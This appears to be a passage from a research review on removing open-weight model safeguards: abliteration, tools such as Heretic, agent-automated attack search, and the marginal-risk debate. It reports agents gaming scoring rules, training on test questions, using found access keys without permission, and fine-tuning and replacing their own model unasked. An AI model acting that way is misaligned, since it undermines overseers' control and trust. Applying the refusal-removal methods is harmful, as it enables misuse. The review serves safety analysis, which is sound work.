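The most effective attack overall did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, so a developer who tested only that attack would have underestimated the danger to the other seven. Searching for the worst attack on each model also narrowed the differences between models. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B scored 0.08 lower with post-training, which includes safety training, than without it. The difference was 0.04 when the researchers compared only the worst attack on each version. A safeguard can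 thus make most attacks less effective and still give little protection against someone who keeps searching for the best one.

Defences designed to resist a weak attack can fail against a stronger one. In another experiment, the researchers adjusted two defences to resist a deliberately weak form of fine-tuning, with little training and few harmful examples. On Qwen3-8B, one of these defences, Booster, cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, so a developer who ran only that attack would have had a strong result to report. When the researchers used the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with either defence on all three models they tried.

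None of the 21 models has more than 8 billion parameters, so "leading" is an overstatement in the title of the University of Waterloo's news release about the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The researchers also ran a few shorter searches on larger models and found them about as easy to tamper with. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under one attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. All the tests concerned refusals, so they don't show how resistant filtered models are to tampering.

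Conventional software that tries known attacks could already break the refusal safeguards of old weights. Because this search already succeeds on every target, a helper model can add little to it. A helper model would matter more against a defence that survives this kind of search, though an attacker could also switch to a different type of attack.

### Simple methods that the designers left out

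SEAM is a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. TAR, the defence that Qi and colleagues re-examined, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Both rest on the assumption that an attacker will fine-tune the model. The May 2026 study used abliteration and prefilling, two well-known methods that involve no training. Prefilling controls how the model's answer begins.

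Prefilling had only a modest effect on the larger models. Abliteration was far more effective. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the success rate against the SEAM model from 2% to 73%, compared with 85% for the same model without SEAM. On two other sets, the success rates were almost as high with SEAM (96% and 93%) as without it (97% on both).

TAR did better on the first set, where abliteration succeeded on only 26% of requests. The defended model was also much less capable, scoring 47% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 68% for the undefended version. TAR's performance elsewhere is unclear because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test.

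The researchers then trained models to withstand abliteration. In a separate comparison, this training reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded 77% of the time, the same as with no defence. Combining the new training with TAR gave the best overall result, though fine-tuning still succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. Adding protection against each newly discovered attack can help, but developers can only do this before they release a model.

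These attacks required no new ideas. Abliteration was already known, and attackers would probably try it before fine-tuning because it takes less compute. An AI agent given a list of published attacks and told to try them all would have found the same weakness. It is harder to say whether agents can break defences that withstand the known methods.

### Agents that do the research

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure this in a different field of AI security, defences against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with small, calculated changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Researchers have published many defences against such images, and other researchers have broken more than thirty of the peer-reviewed ones. Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the description and code of a defence and asked them to write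 a program that defeats it.

Of the benchmark's 75 defences, 51 come from real research code, which is often untidy and poorly documented. The other 24 are published defences that were rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse. In the first round of tests, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real ones broke 21%.

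The published version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of several agents broke 37%. Opus 4 scored only slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the course exercises (79% against 75%), but it broke more than twice as many real defences. Tests based only on such exercises would have missed most of that progress. Models have improved much since Opus 4, so these scores are best read as a minimum for what agents can do today.

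The study also suggests why automation could matter even if agents never surpass the best human attackers. Breaking one more defence rarely counts as a research contribution, so researchers tend to publish attacks that defeat eight or ten at once. As a result, many defences receive little expert attention. Many older open-weight models probably receive little too, and an agent could work on each of them for the cost of computing.

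*Claudini* (2026) applied agents to a problem closer to language-model safeguards. The agents wrote and improved algorithms that construct adversarial inputs, which are texts meant to make a model produce a chosen output. The researchers gave the agents 33 published algorithms with their results and an automatic scoring program. The agents then proposed, tested and revised new versions, usually about 100 times.

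One experiment tested attacks on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for other AI systems. The best published algorithm got 48% of 40 harmful test messages past it. In two separate runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that got 75% and 80% through.

The agents' algorithms also worked on models that the agents had not used during development. The researchers had agents develop algorithms on three small models, then tested the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. The best one succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best published algorithm succeeded 82% of the time, even after conventional software had tuned its settings. An attacker could therefore do most of the searching on small models and use the large target only at the end.

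For comparison, conventional software searched over the settings of 25 published algorithms, with 100 trials for each. Claude beat the software's best result on the sixth attempt, and Claude's best version had about a tenth of the software's remaining error.

Most of this progress came from combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new method. The agents depended heavily on the collection of earlier work. Scores measured how far an algorithm was from forcing the chosen output, so lower was better. Claude reached 0.12 with the full collection, but only 2.12 when it started with a single published algorithm and an internet connection. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the collection and 6.03 without it. Without the collection, both agents did worse than the conventional software had done with it.

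Carlini and colleagues had found almost the opposite a year earlier. Giving their agents a paper that explained how to break a particular defence didn't noticeably improve the results, and they concluded that the models weren't yet capable enough to use it. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but agents seem to have become better at using published research. If so, old weights become more exposed both as agents improve and as the literature they draw on grows.

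The agents still needed supervision. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began exploiting the scoring rules instead of improving the algorithm, which produced excellent scores in development but no benefit on the held-out messages. GPT-5.5 found a loophole within eight attempts, which the researchers told it to stop using. An attacker who didn't keep some tests hidden from the agent could easily mistake the resulting scores for success.

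Developers of closed models could try to stop their models from doing such work, but an attacker could use an open-weight model instead. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced algorithms about as good as Claude's and did better on the smaller version of Meta's model, with 92% to Claude's 84%. Developers can run the same kind of search on their own safeguards before release, and the researchers argue that this should be the minimum test for any new defence.

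### From adversarial inputs to changed weights

The algorithms in *Claudini* leave the target's weights unchanged, so the paper doesn't show that agents can find better ways to fine-tune or edit an old model. There are good reasons to expect similar progress with tampering, though. An agent needs much the same materials for either kind of search. Researchers have published many tampering methods with their code, and *TamperBench* has collected a number of them with automatic scoring.

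There is less evidence on agents that search for useful changes to weights, and the most relevant experiment had harmless aims. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a single agent edited a small language model to improve it at tasks such as solving differential equations and recognising emotions, and to remove neurons it didn't need. With no hints and a limited number of tests, the agent worked out where and how to edit the model. In all three runs on differential equations, it also noticed that the score depended partly on how the model wrote its formulas, and it separated this from the mathematics.

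Once the agent had found a solution, procedures that used no language model could reproduce much of the result. The researchers conclude that the agent is most useful for discovering where and how to intervene. If tampering works the same way, one person with a capable helper model could find a method and publish it as an ordinary program, and later attackers wouldn't need one. Something similar has already happened with abliteration, which people discovered and then automated.

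Effective tampering attacks are harder to search for in some respects, because each attempt to restore missing knowledge can require a long training run, and many such runs are expensive. An agent could save money by testing ideas on smaller models first, as in *Claudini*, but nobody knows how well the results would carry over to larger ones.

Scoring the answers is a bigger problem, because a program can detect a refusal much more easily than a wrong answer. A search that rewards confident-sounding answers will find attacks that produce them, whether or not they are true.

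A search over attack methods also can't supply facts that a model never learned because they were filtered out of its training data, so it threatens refusal training and unlearning much more directly than data filtering.

### Newer models against newer methods

Older models should become easier to attack if attack methods keep improving, and newer models should be harder to attack than older ones if safety training improves too. The developer of a new form of abliteration claimed that both attacks and safety training were improving, with the standard methods increasingly failing on recent models while the new one still worked.

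Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. He applied three or four versions of standard abliteration and the new, optimisation-based form to every model. Each method had 100 trials and the same limit on how far it could change the model's behaviour on harmless requests. He then used an AI judge to measure how many of 972 other harmful requests the edited models still refused.

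The first two columns of figures show the newer release's refusal rate after editing minus the older release's, in percentage points, so a negative number means the newer release refused less often. The last column gives the lowest refusal rate that any method achieved on each release.

| Model pair | Standard methods, average | New method | Lowest refusal rate, older → newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% → 14.0% |
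| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% → 18.0% |

The new method lost much less effectiveness than the standard methods on the newer Gemma and OLMo releases, but apparently lost more on the newer large Qwen model. On Mistral Small, the effectiveness of both the new and standard methods barely changed between releases.

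One standard abliteration method left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of the harmful requests, slightly more than before the edit. The new method left it refusing 0.6%. A developer who had tried only the standard method would have wrongly concluded that abliteration didn't work on this model.

Among the five older releases, the new method beat the best standard method on only two. It reduced the refusal rate of Gemma-2-27B to 26.6%, compared with 45.2% for the best standard method, and that of Qwen2.5-7B to 4.7%, compared with 12.2%. On the other three, a standard method had already reduced the rate to about 4%, which left little room for improvement. Some of the standard methods are quite recent, so these results don't show that the original form of abliteration was enough.

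Most of the individual differences are uncertain because Young ran each method only once on each of the larger models. When he repeated the runs on the small Qwen pair, the refusal rate for the same model and method typically varied by about 9 points. He allowed for this variation in two ways, and the only change between releases that clearly held up under both was the increase for OLMo with the standard methods. The results also depended on the choice of requests. With the standard methods, the newer Gemma model refused requests for malicious code 49 points more often, but refused requests from public test sets 7 points less often.

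Even the OLMo result shows resistance to particular methods more than to attack in general. Young also tested eight abliterated models that other people had published, and four of them refused less often than the best version his search had found for the same model. One of the four, a version of Olmo-3.1-32B, refused 0.7% of harmful requests, and its average score on tests of general ability was within one point of the original model's. The standard methods in Young's study had left Olmo-3.1-32B refusing between 42% and 68% of harmful requests, and the new method had left it refusing 10.8%.

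## Help for attackers without technical skill

The public abliterated models that outperformed Young's own search are free to download, so attackers can use them without the skill to make them. An attacker without that skill can also run a packaged tool that removes refusals automatically, follow a chatbot's advice, or give the job to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself.

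| Route | What the attacker still has to know |
|---|---|
| Downloading an altered model | Which copy to trust, and how to run it |
| Running a packaged tool | Which models the available hardware can handle, and whether the edit worked |
| Following a chatbot's advice | How to carry out each step, describe what went wrong and notice bad advice |
| Using a coding agent | What to ask for, and how to tell whether the finished model does it |

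Downloads and packaged tools don't require a helper model. They rely on the skill of whoever worked out the method, so they defeat only the safeguard that person had in mind, which is usually refusal training. A chatbot or an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar target, but the attacker then has to judge whether the new approach is working.

### Ready-made models and one-command tools

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of how language models process text internally, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security firm 10a Labs. A free program called Heretic then reduced the work to a single command. The firm counted 3,471 original models with their safety training deliberately removed on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. About 89 a month appeared in the 22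 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Heretic probably wasn't the only cause. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the period after its release, people using other methods were still producing about 155 models a month, well above the earlier monthly total. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, since about a fifth of all the originals had no indication of their method.

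Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used the program to make more than 3,500 models, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Financial Times journalists used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' reprint of the report, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

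The 10a Labs figures imply only about 800 Heretic originals by early March, two months before Weidmann gave his total. Growth in those two months may explain part of the difference. He may also have included repackaged copies, which volunteers compress to run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs found 8,164 such copies, or 2.4 for every original.

Other counts vary with what they include. An NPR report from May 2026, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public), puts the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at more than 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reports that by late November, more than 9,000 had "abliterated" in their names. An earlier and much broader search, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That total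 isn't a count of models with safeguards removed, because it includes GPT-J, which dates from before refusal training was common.

Download totals don't show how many people use these models or what for, because software often downloads the same model repeatedly and outsiders can't observe a model running on a private machine. 10a Labs looked for indirect evidence in public code and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. An AI model classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, but the researchers didn't check its accuracy against human judgements, so that share is a rough estimate.

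The applications also suggest that people need more than a supply of stripped models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began several months before Heretic appeared, and the researchers connect it with software that made models easy to install and run. For people without technical skill, running a model may have been a bigger obstacle than removing its refusals, which others had already done.

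### What an unskilled user gets

A packaged tool can finish without an error and still produce a poor result. In Young's tests, the best model from his own search for Qwen3.8-27B refused 14.0% of harmful requests, while the best public version refused 1.4%. Another public version, made with the same new method and default settings as one of his runs, refused 26.4% of requests, while the model from his run refused 40.4%. A person who ran the tool once could not tell whether the result was good or bad for that model.

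Heretic's own refusal counts are only a partial guide. The tool looks for typical refusal phrases near the beginning of each answer, so it can miss answers that avoid those phrases but give no real help. Across 42 edited models, this method and an independent AI judge found about the same number of refusals on average, but for a typical model they differed by 7 percentage points, in either direction. Young also cites an unreviewed practitioner report in which phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests and an AI judge found more than 33.

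A model that is willing to answer is not necessarily competent. In earlier work that Young reviews, an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Edits can also reduce ability. One of the control edits in Young's study lowered Gemma-4-31B's average score on general tests by 21 points.

Some side effects are harder to notice. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested several model families using 21,600 decisions under uncertainty and found that removing refusals also changed how the models decided. Someone who downloads a model edited this way to answer questions or plan something may therefore get different judgements than the original would give, with no sign that the edit caused the difference.

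Most abliterated models come from individuals, so downloaders also have to trust strangers. Harabor and colleagues point out that an uploader could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by changing the models' internal activations. Their general-purpose method did no better than random changes. A method based on the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger.

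Models stripped of their safeguards can still do harm, especially once people connect them to tools. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) applied a known refusal-removal method to four families of open-weight models. They tested the models as agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require several steps and the use of tools. The unaltered models refused 29% to 85% of the time, and the altered ones 0% to 3%. Harmful task completion reached 73% on gpt-oss-120b, the highest result they report.

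The models kept most of their general knowledge and their accuracy in calling tools. Three of the four families also stayed as resistant as before to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. That resistance would help an attacker, because it makes the agent harder for others to divert.

Siu and colleagues conclude that anyone who can download an open-weight model can turn it into a capable harmful agent by following a known method. Their measurements are better evidence that the method works than that anyone could use it, because the researchers altered and tested the models themselves. But a novice could get much the same result if an expert published the altered weights.

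Results are less certain for the largest models. The counter-terrorism researchers who ran the pilot benchmark mentioned earlier consider abliteration unreliable at that scale and say it often reduces a model's performance. They also note that other researchers have removed refusals from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. It isn't publicly known whether its 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, Kimi K3, resists the same treatment. Most evidence about packaged tools comes from much smaller models. The largest model in Young's study had 32 billion parameters, and 41% of the altered models and copies in the 10a Labs survey had between 3 and 8 billion.

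Few individuals could run a model of Kimi K3's size, but a company could run an altered version and sell access to it. Similar businesses already exist for smaller models. 10a Labs describes one that charges for uncensored models by the amount of text they process. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (September 2026) covers a start-up that makes money by removing refusals from models, which helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse. Customers of a hosted service need neither hardware nor technical knowledge. However, they give up some privacy because the company can keep records, and it can also close their accounts.

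### Advice from a chatbot, work from an agent

A chatbot can explain an error message or write a missing piece of code, but the user still has to run the code and report what happened. Novices often don't know which details to include. A coding agent avoids much of this problem because it reads the error itself, changes the program and tries again.

One forum user reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, readily helped remove refusals from an open-weight model when the user presented the work as research. The agent wrote the prompts, applied the method on rented servers and refined its approach. This single account includes no measurements. The user also knew the relevant techniques by name, so the account is little evidence of how well a beginner would do.

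Irregular, an AI security company, described a more controlled experiment in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026). Its researchers gave a coding agent a routine maintenance job and did not ask it to change a model. An application meant to translate plain English into an invented query language was getting every held-out test question wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem.

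The application and the agent ran on the same open-weight model. The agent had access to the model's weights and to training software, and it could replace the running model. It identified the model as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it, and installed the new version for the application and for future copies of itself. The researchers had never told it to train or replace anything.

Agents didn't always behave this way. More capable models, and those with access to weights and training tools, were more likely to propose training. They were less likely to propose it when there was an obvious repair to make in the application's code. Agents were also less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

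Irregular separately showed that when an agent retrained a model, the model could lose a refusal it had learned. The change affected every service and agent that used the model. Together, the two results suggest that a user who asks an agent to fix something else could weaken a safeguard without understanding the method or even intending to. However, the researchers had already given the agent access to the weights, training tools and replacement system. A novice with an ordinary laptop would first have to arrange these, or find an agent that could.

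The maintenance task was also easy to check. The researchers could compare each translation with the correct query, so the agent could measure whether its training had worked. An attacker who wants accurate answers about a dangerous subject has no comparable set of correct answers to check against.

### How well agents can train models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank et al., 2026) measured how well AI agents train models without human guidance. Each agent received a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant, and a test on which to raise the model's score. The agent had ten hours on one high-end processor to find data, choose a training method and train the model. The best agent in the March 2026 paper averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for assistant models trained by the original developers.

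More recent agents have done better on one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The figures in the next table come from *TrainExplorer* (2026) and combine seven tests of mathematics, science, programming, health questions, tool use and open-ended conversation. They aren't comparable with the March averages, which cover several base models. The last column gives the performance-gap measure introduced earlier, using the base model as the lower mark and the developer's assistant version as the upper one.

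| Who trained the model | Combined score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5% | 0% |
| Agent using GPT-5.5 | 27.5% | 57% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 65% |
| Agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 79% |
| The developer, Alibaba | 44.8% | 100% |

An agent can thus do most of what this benchmark measures in a developer's later training, at least for a small model. Scores varied widely between tests, though, which the totals don't show. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official model on tool use, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored far lower on open-ended conversation, 13.6% to 49.2%. Opus 4.8's version scored only 47.0% on tool use but did better on conversation than Sol's, with 37.2%. A user who checked only the agent's strongest test would greatly overestimate the model.

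The scores can also improve without a more capable helper model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several projects that got better results by giving agents a more structured way to plan, find data, train and keep records. Its own approach creates practice tasks that models can learn the work from. People will probably package these workflows too, so beginners won't have to design their own.

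Some agents in the original study cheated by training on the test questions, using access keys they had found to generate data without permission, or downloading an assistant model that somebody else had trained. Downloading would make sense if the agent's user only wanted a model without refusals, since many are available. Training on the test questions would be much worse for an attacker who wanted to add knowledge the model lacked, because the new model could score well on the test and still be useless for anything else.

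The agents in *PostTrainBench* turned base models into better assistants. Plenty of public data exists for this, and the agents had a test to guide them. No task involved defeating a safeguard. The results are good evidence that agents can do the engineering a fine-tuning attack requires, but much weaker evidence that they can teach a model dangerous knowledge it never learned.

### Where an AI helper could make a difference

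An AI helper now adds little to a novice's ability to remove ordinary refusal training, because the novice can use a packaged tool or a model already stripped of it. An agent may save the novice an afternoon by installing the software and dealing with errors. It may also help with a new model that the packaged tools don't yet support, but Weidmann's 90 minutes for Gemma 4 suggests such delays can be very short.

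A tool like Heretic can make a filtered model willing to answer, but it can't supply the facts that were filtered out of the training data. To add them, the attacker has to assemble accurate training text, decide when the model has learned enough, and check that its answers would work in practice.

A coding agent could collect the data and train the model, but judging the content is harder to delegate. If the same agent writes the training text and grades the new model's answers, it may make the same mistake both times and fail to notice it. An attacker could check the work with another company's model, though models trained on similar data may share some errors.

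Unlearned models probably fall between the two cases. A novice would benefit from an agent that could choose among the known methods of recovering the removed knowledge. But if one of these methods worked easily, someone would probably publish the recovered model, and later users wouldn't need the agent.

No published controlled experiment seems to have tested how much AI helps novices tamper with safeguards. Such an experiment would give people without machine-learning experience the same harmless target, such as a model trained to refuse questions about an invented subject. Some participants would have only a search engine, while others would have a chatbot or a coding agent. The researchers would measure whether participants changed the model successfully and whether they could tell if they had succeeded.

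The closest evidence concerns biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models greatly improved novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks, often to expert level or beyond. The models' safeguards did little to stop the novices. Those who relied more on the models' answers tended to do better.

This makes it plausible that novices would also do much better at tampering with an AI helper, particularly since current models tend to be stronger at programming than at laboratory science. But a model's help is useful only when the model is right, and benchmark tasks have known answers. The same researchers found that giving novices plausible but false information often stopped them more effectively than refusing to answer. That matters for stripped models because Young cites a defence that turns most answers to dangerous questions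 into convincing falsehoods, without trying to prevent refusal removal. A novice could run a packaged tool on such a model, see it answer every question, and not realise that the attack had failed.

A helper model would need detailed knowledge of the dangerous subject to detect those falsehoods reliably. If it had that knowledge, the attacker might do better to ask it directly, unless its own safeguards prevented it from answering.

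## When old weights are worth attacking if newer models exist

An attacker with a later AI model good enough to remove an old model's safeguards may not need the old model. The later model might answer the attacker's dangerous questions itself, or a newer open-weight model might answer them better. The old model's safeguards would then protect nobody, however hard they were to remove.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

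This objection rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do by other means. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the idea central to the debate about open weights. Under their framework, analysts first identify a specific threat, the existing risk from it and the existing defences against it. They then assess whether open models add to that risk, how easily society could defend against the added risk, and which assumptions their answer depends on. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged six of seven earlier analyses of misuse incomplete by this standard.

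The answer also depends on the baseline. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) chose a demanding one in its 2024 report on open-weight models, counting a risk as marginal only if it is greater than with closed models, greater than with other technologies or less capable AI, and greater than with weights that are already public. NTIA meant the comparison with existing weights for new releases, because nobody can withdraw old ones. But the same reasoning suggests that an old model adds little risk once people can download an equally capable model without safeguards. NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

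In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) question whether attackers really switch to the most dangerous model available. They examined the safety policies of AI companies, at least six of which refer in some way to the risk from competitors' models. A company might weaken its own protections on the grounds that a rival's model is already as dangerous. They argue that this leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt that attackers always know about the rival's model or can always switch, and they think using both would probably help at least sometimes.

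Small additions can also accumulate. If each release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, ten releases add 63%, though every developer can truthfully say it added little. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives this as a reason not to measure each model against the most dangerous ones already available. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would show the accumulated increase. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models, a comparison that Transformer says rests on "a moving target". The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* adds that other people's recklessness is a poor excuse for putting lives at risk.

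These are good arguments against using marginal risk to excuse a new release. They are weaker against the claim that an attacker who has something better will leave old weights alone, because what attackers choose depends on their options.

### What an attacker would choose

| Option | Attraction | Obstacle | When it is likely to be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer open-weight model with weak safeguards | More capable, and often available already stripped | Hardware, for the largest models | Usually, at present |
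| Old open-weight model, repaired with a helper | Runs privately, and nobody can withdraw it | The safeguard, then the model's limited ability | When newer open models are scarce, well protected or too large to run |
| Newer model with strong safeguards | The most capable | The safeguards, and monitoring if the model is closed | When the attacker can get past the safeguards cheaply |

An attacker has reason to repair the old model only if that is the best way to get the capability a task requires, given the money, time, skill and risk of detection involved.

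Suppose a job would cost an attacker $500 on the old model without its safeguard, and breaking the safeguard costs $10,000. The same job costs $2,000 on a newer unprotected model and $50,000 on a newer protected one. The attacker will use the newer unprotected model. The old safeguard therefore adds $1,500 to the attacker's cost, far less than the $10,000 needed to break it.

Now suppose a helper cuts the cost of breaking the safeguard to $1,000. The old model becomes the cheapest option at $1,500, but the attacker saves only $500 compared with using the newer unprotected model. If that newer model didn't exist, the same helper would have cut the attacker's cost from $10,500 to $1,500. Estimates of how much helpers weaken old safeguards are therefore of little use without an estimate of what else an attacker could use.

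Many tasks don't require the best model. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to keep using already released image models to make sexual images of others without their consent, even if future models have robust safeguards. Many of the released models can run on a phone or laptop. An old model may be useless for a much harder task, even after a successful attack on its safeguards.

### How far open models trail closed ones

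Whether an attacker can find a newer unprotected model depends partly on how quickly open-weight developers catch up with closed ones. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in the first five months of 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the lag was around three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

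More recent figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

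The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

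If this pace continues, an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards can expect an open-weight model of similar ability within roughly three to seven months. Benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities, so the wait for one that works equally well in practice could be longer.

New open-weight models overtake old ones, but the old ones don't immediately become useless. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 140.8, and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. But a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scores 145.8, less than six points below Kimi K2.6, and all these scores are uncertain by several points. An attacker whose task was just within the Qwen model's abilities would have had little reason to replace it nine months later.

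### A closed helper that does only harmless work

A well-protected closed model may refuse a dangerous request but still write ordinary software or explain ordinary science. An old model stripped of its refusals is less capable but more likely to comply. An attacker might get more from using both than from either alone.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this idea by dividing harmful tasks between two models. A capable model did the difficult but harmless work, and a weaker open-weight model did the simpler, harmful part. The researchers didn't have to defeat the capable model's safeguards because they never asked it for anything it would refuse.

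One of the study's tests covered 300 programming tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. The table gives success rates for four of the five weaker models. The "alone" column shows the better result from two methods, doing the whole task at once and dividing it into parts. Claude 3 Haiku was the least capable of the three helpers in the study, and Claude 3 Opus the most capable.

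| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B did far better together than either did alone, with Opus scoring 0% by itself. Combinations also did better in the other experiments, which covered hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative posts aimed at simulated users, though the gains were often smaller. On the hacking scripts, for example, Mixtral's score rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus.

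Jones and colleagues conclude that the risk will grow as both the weaker and the stronger models improve. In the programming test, the choice of weaker model affected success much more than the choice of stronger model. With Opus as the stronger model, the success rate ranged from 4% to almost 50% depending on the weaker one. For the four models in the table, replacing Haiku with Opus raised the success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points, though the increase for Llama 2 70B was within the margin of error. The fifth model, Llama 2 7B, did slightly worse with Opus (10%) than with Haiku (11%). Size alone didn't predict success, since Mistral 7B did better than Llama 2 70B.

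The researchers used tasks written by an AI model and had GPT-4 judge the code. They made only limited attempts to persuade the capable models not to refuse, and they suspect that stronger attempts would have worked for some tasks. All the models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current pairs. The experiments do support Williams and colleagues' view that two models can be more dangerous together than either is alone.

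None of this favours old weights, though, because an attacker could pair the same closed model with the newest open-weight model that someone has stripped of its safeguards. The newer model would usually work better, so the old one is worth using only if newer models are harder to strip or run.

### What training leaves behind

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the attacker needs the capable model for every new task, and the company that runs it might notice a pattern in the requests, close the account or improve its filters. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead trained an open-weight model on the capable model's answers, which requires the capable model only while the attacker is collecting the data. After training, the attacker can copy the improved weights or use them offline, and the company can't undo the improvement by cutting off access.

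How much the model gains depends on its own ability, and the smallest student that Kaunismaa and colleagues tested closed the smallest share of its gap to the helper. Suppose an old open-weight model scores 2 on some dangerous task, a newer one scores 6, and the helper scores 10. Training that closes 40% of the gap to the helper would raise the old model to 5.2, still below the newer model's original score, and the newer model to 7.6. The old model would have to close more than half its gap to beat the newer model's original score.

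An attacker might not care whether better models exist, as long as the old one can do the task. If the task requires a score of 5, training that raises an old model from below 5 to at least 5 makes it dangerous. Kaunismaa and colleagues warn that if a closed model far exceeds some dangerous level of capability, training an open-weight model on its answers could push the open-weight model past that level too.

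### An open helper that anyone can modify

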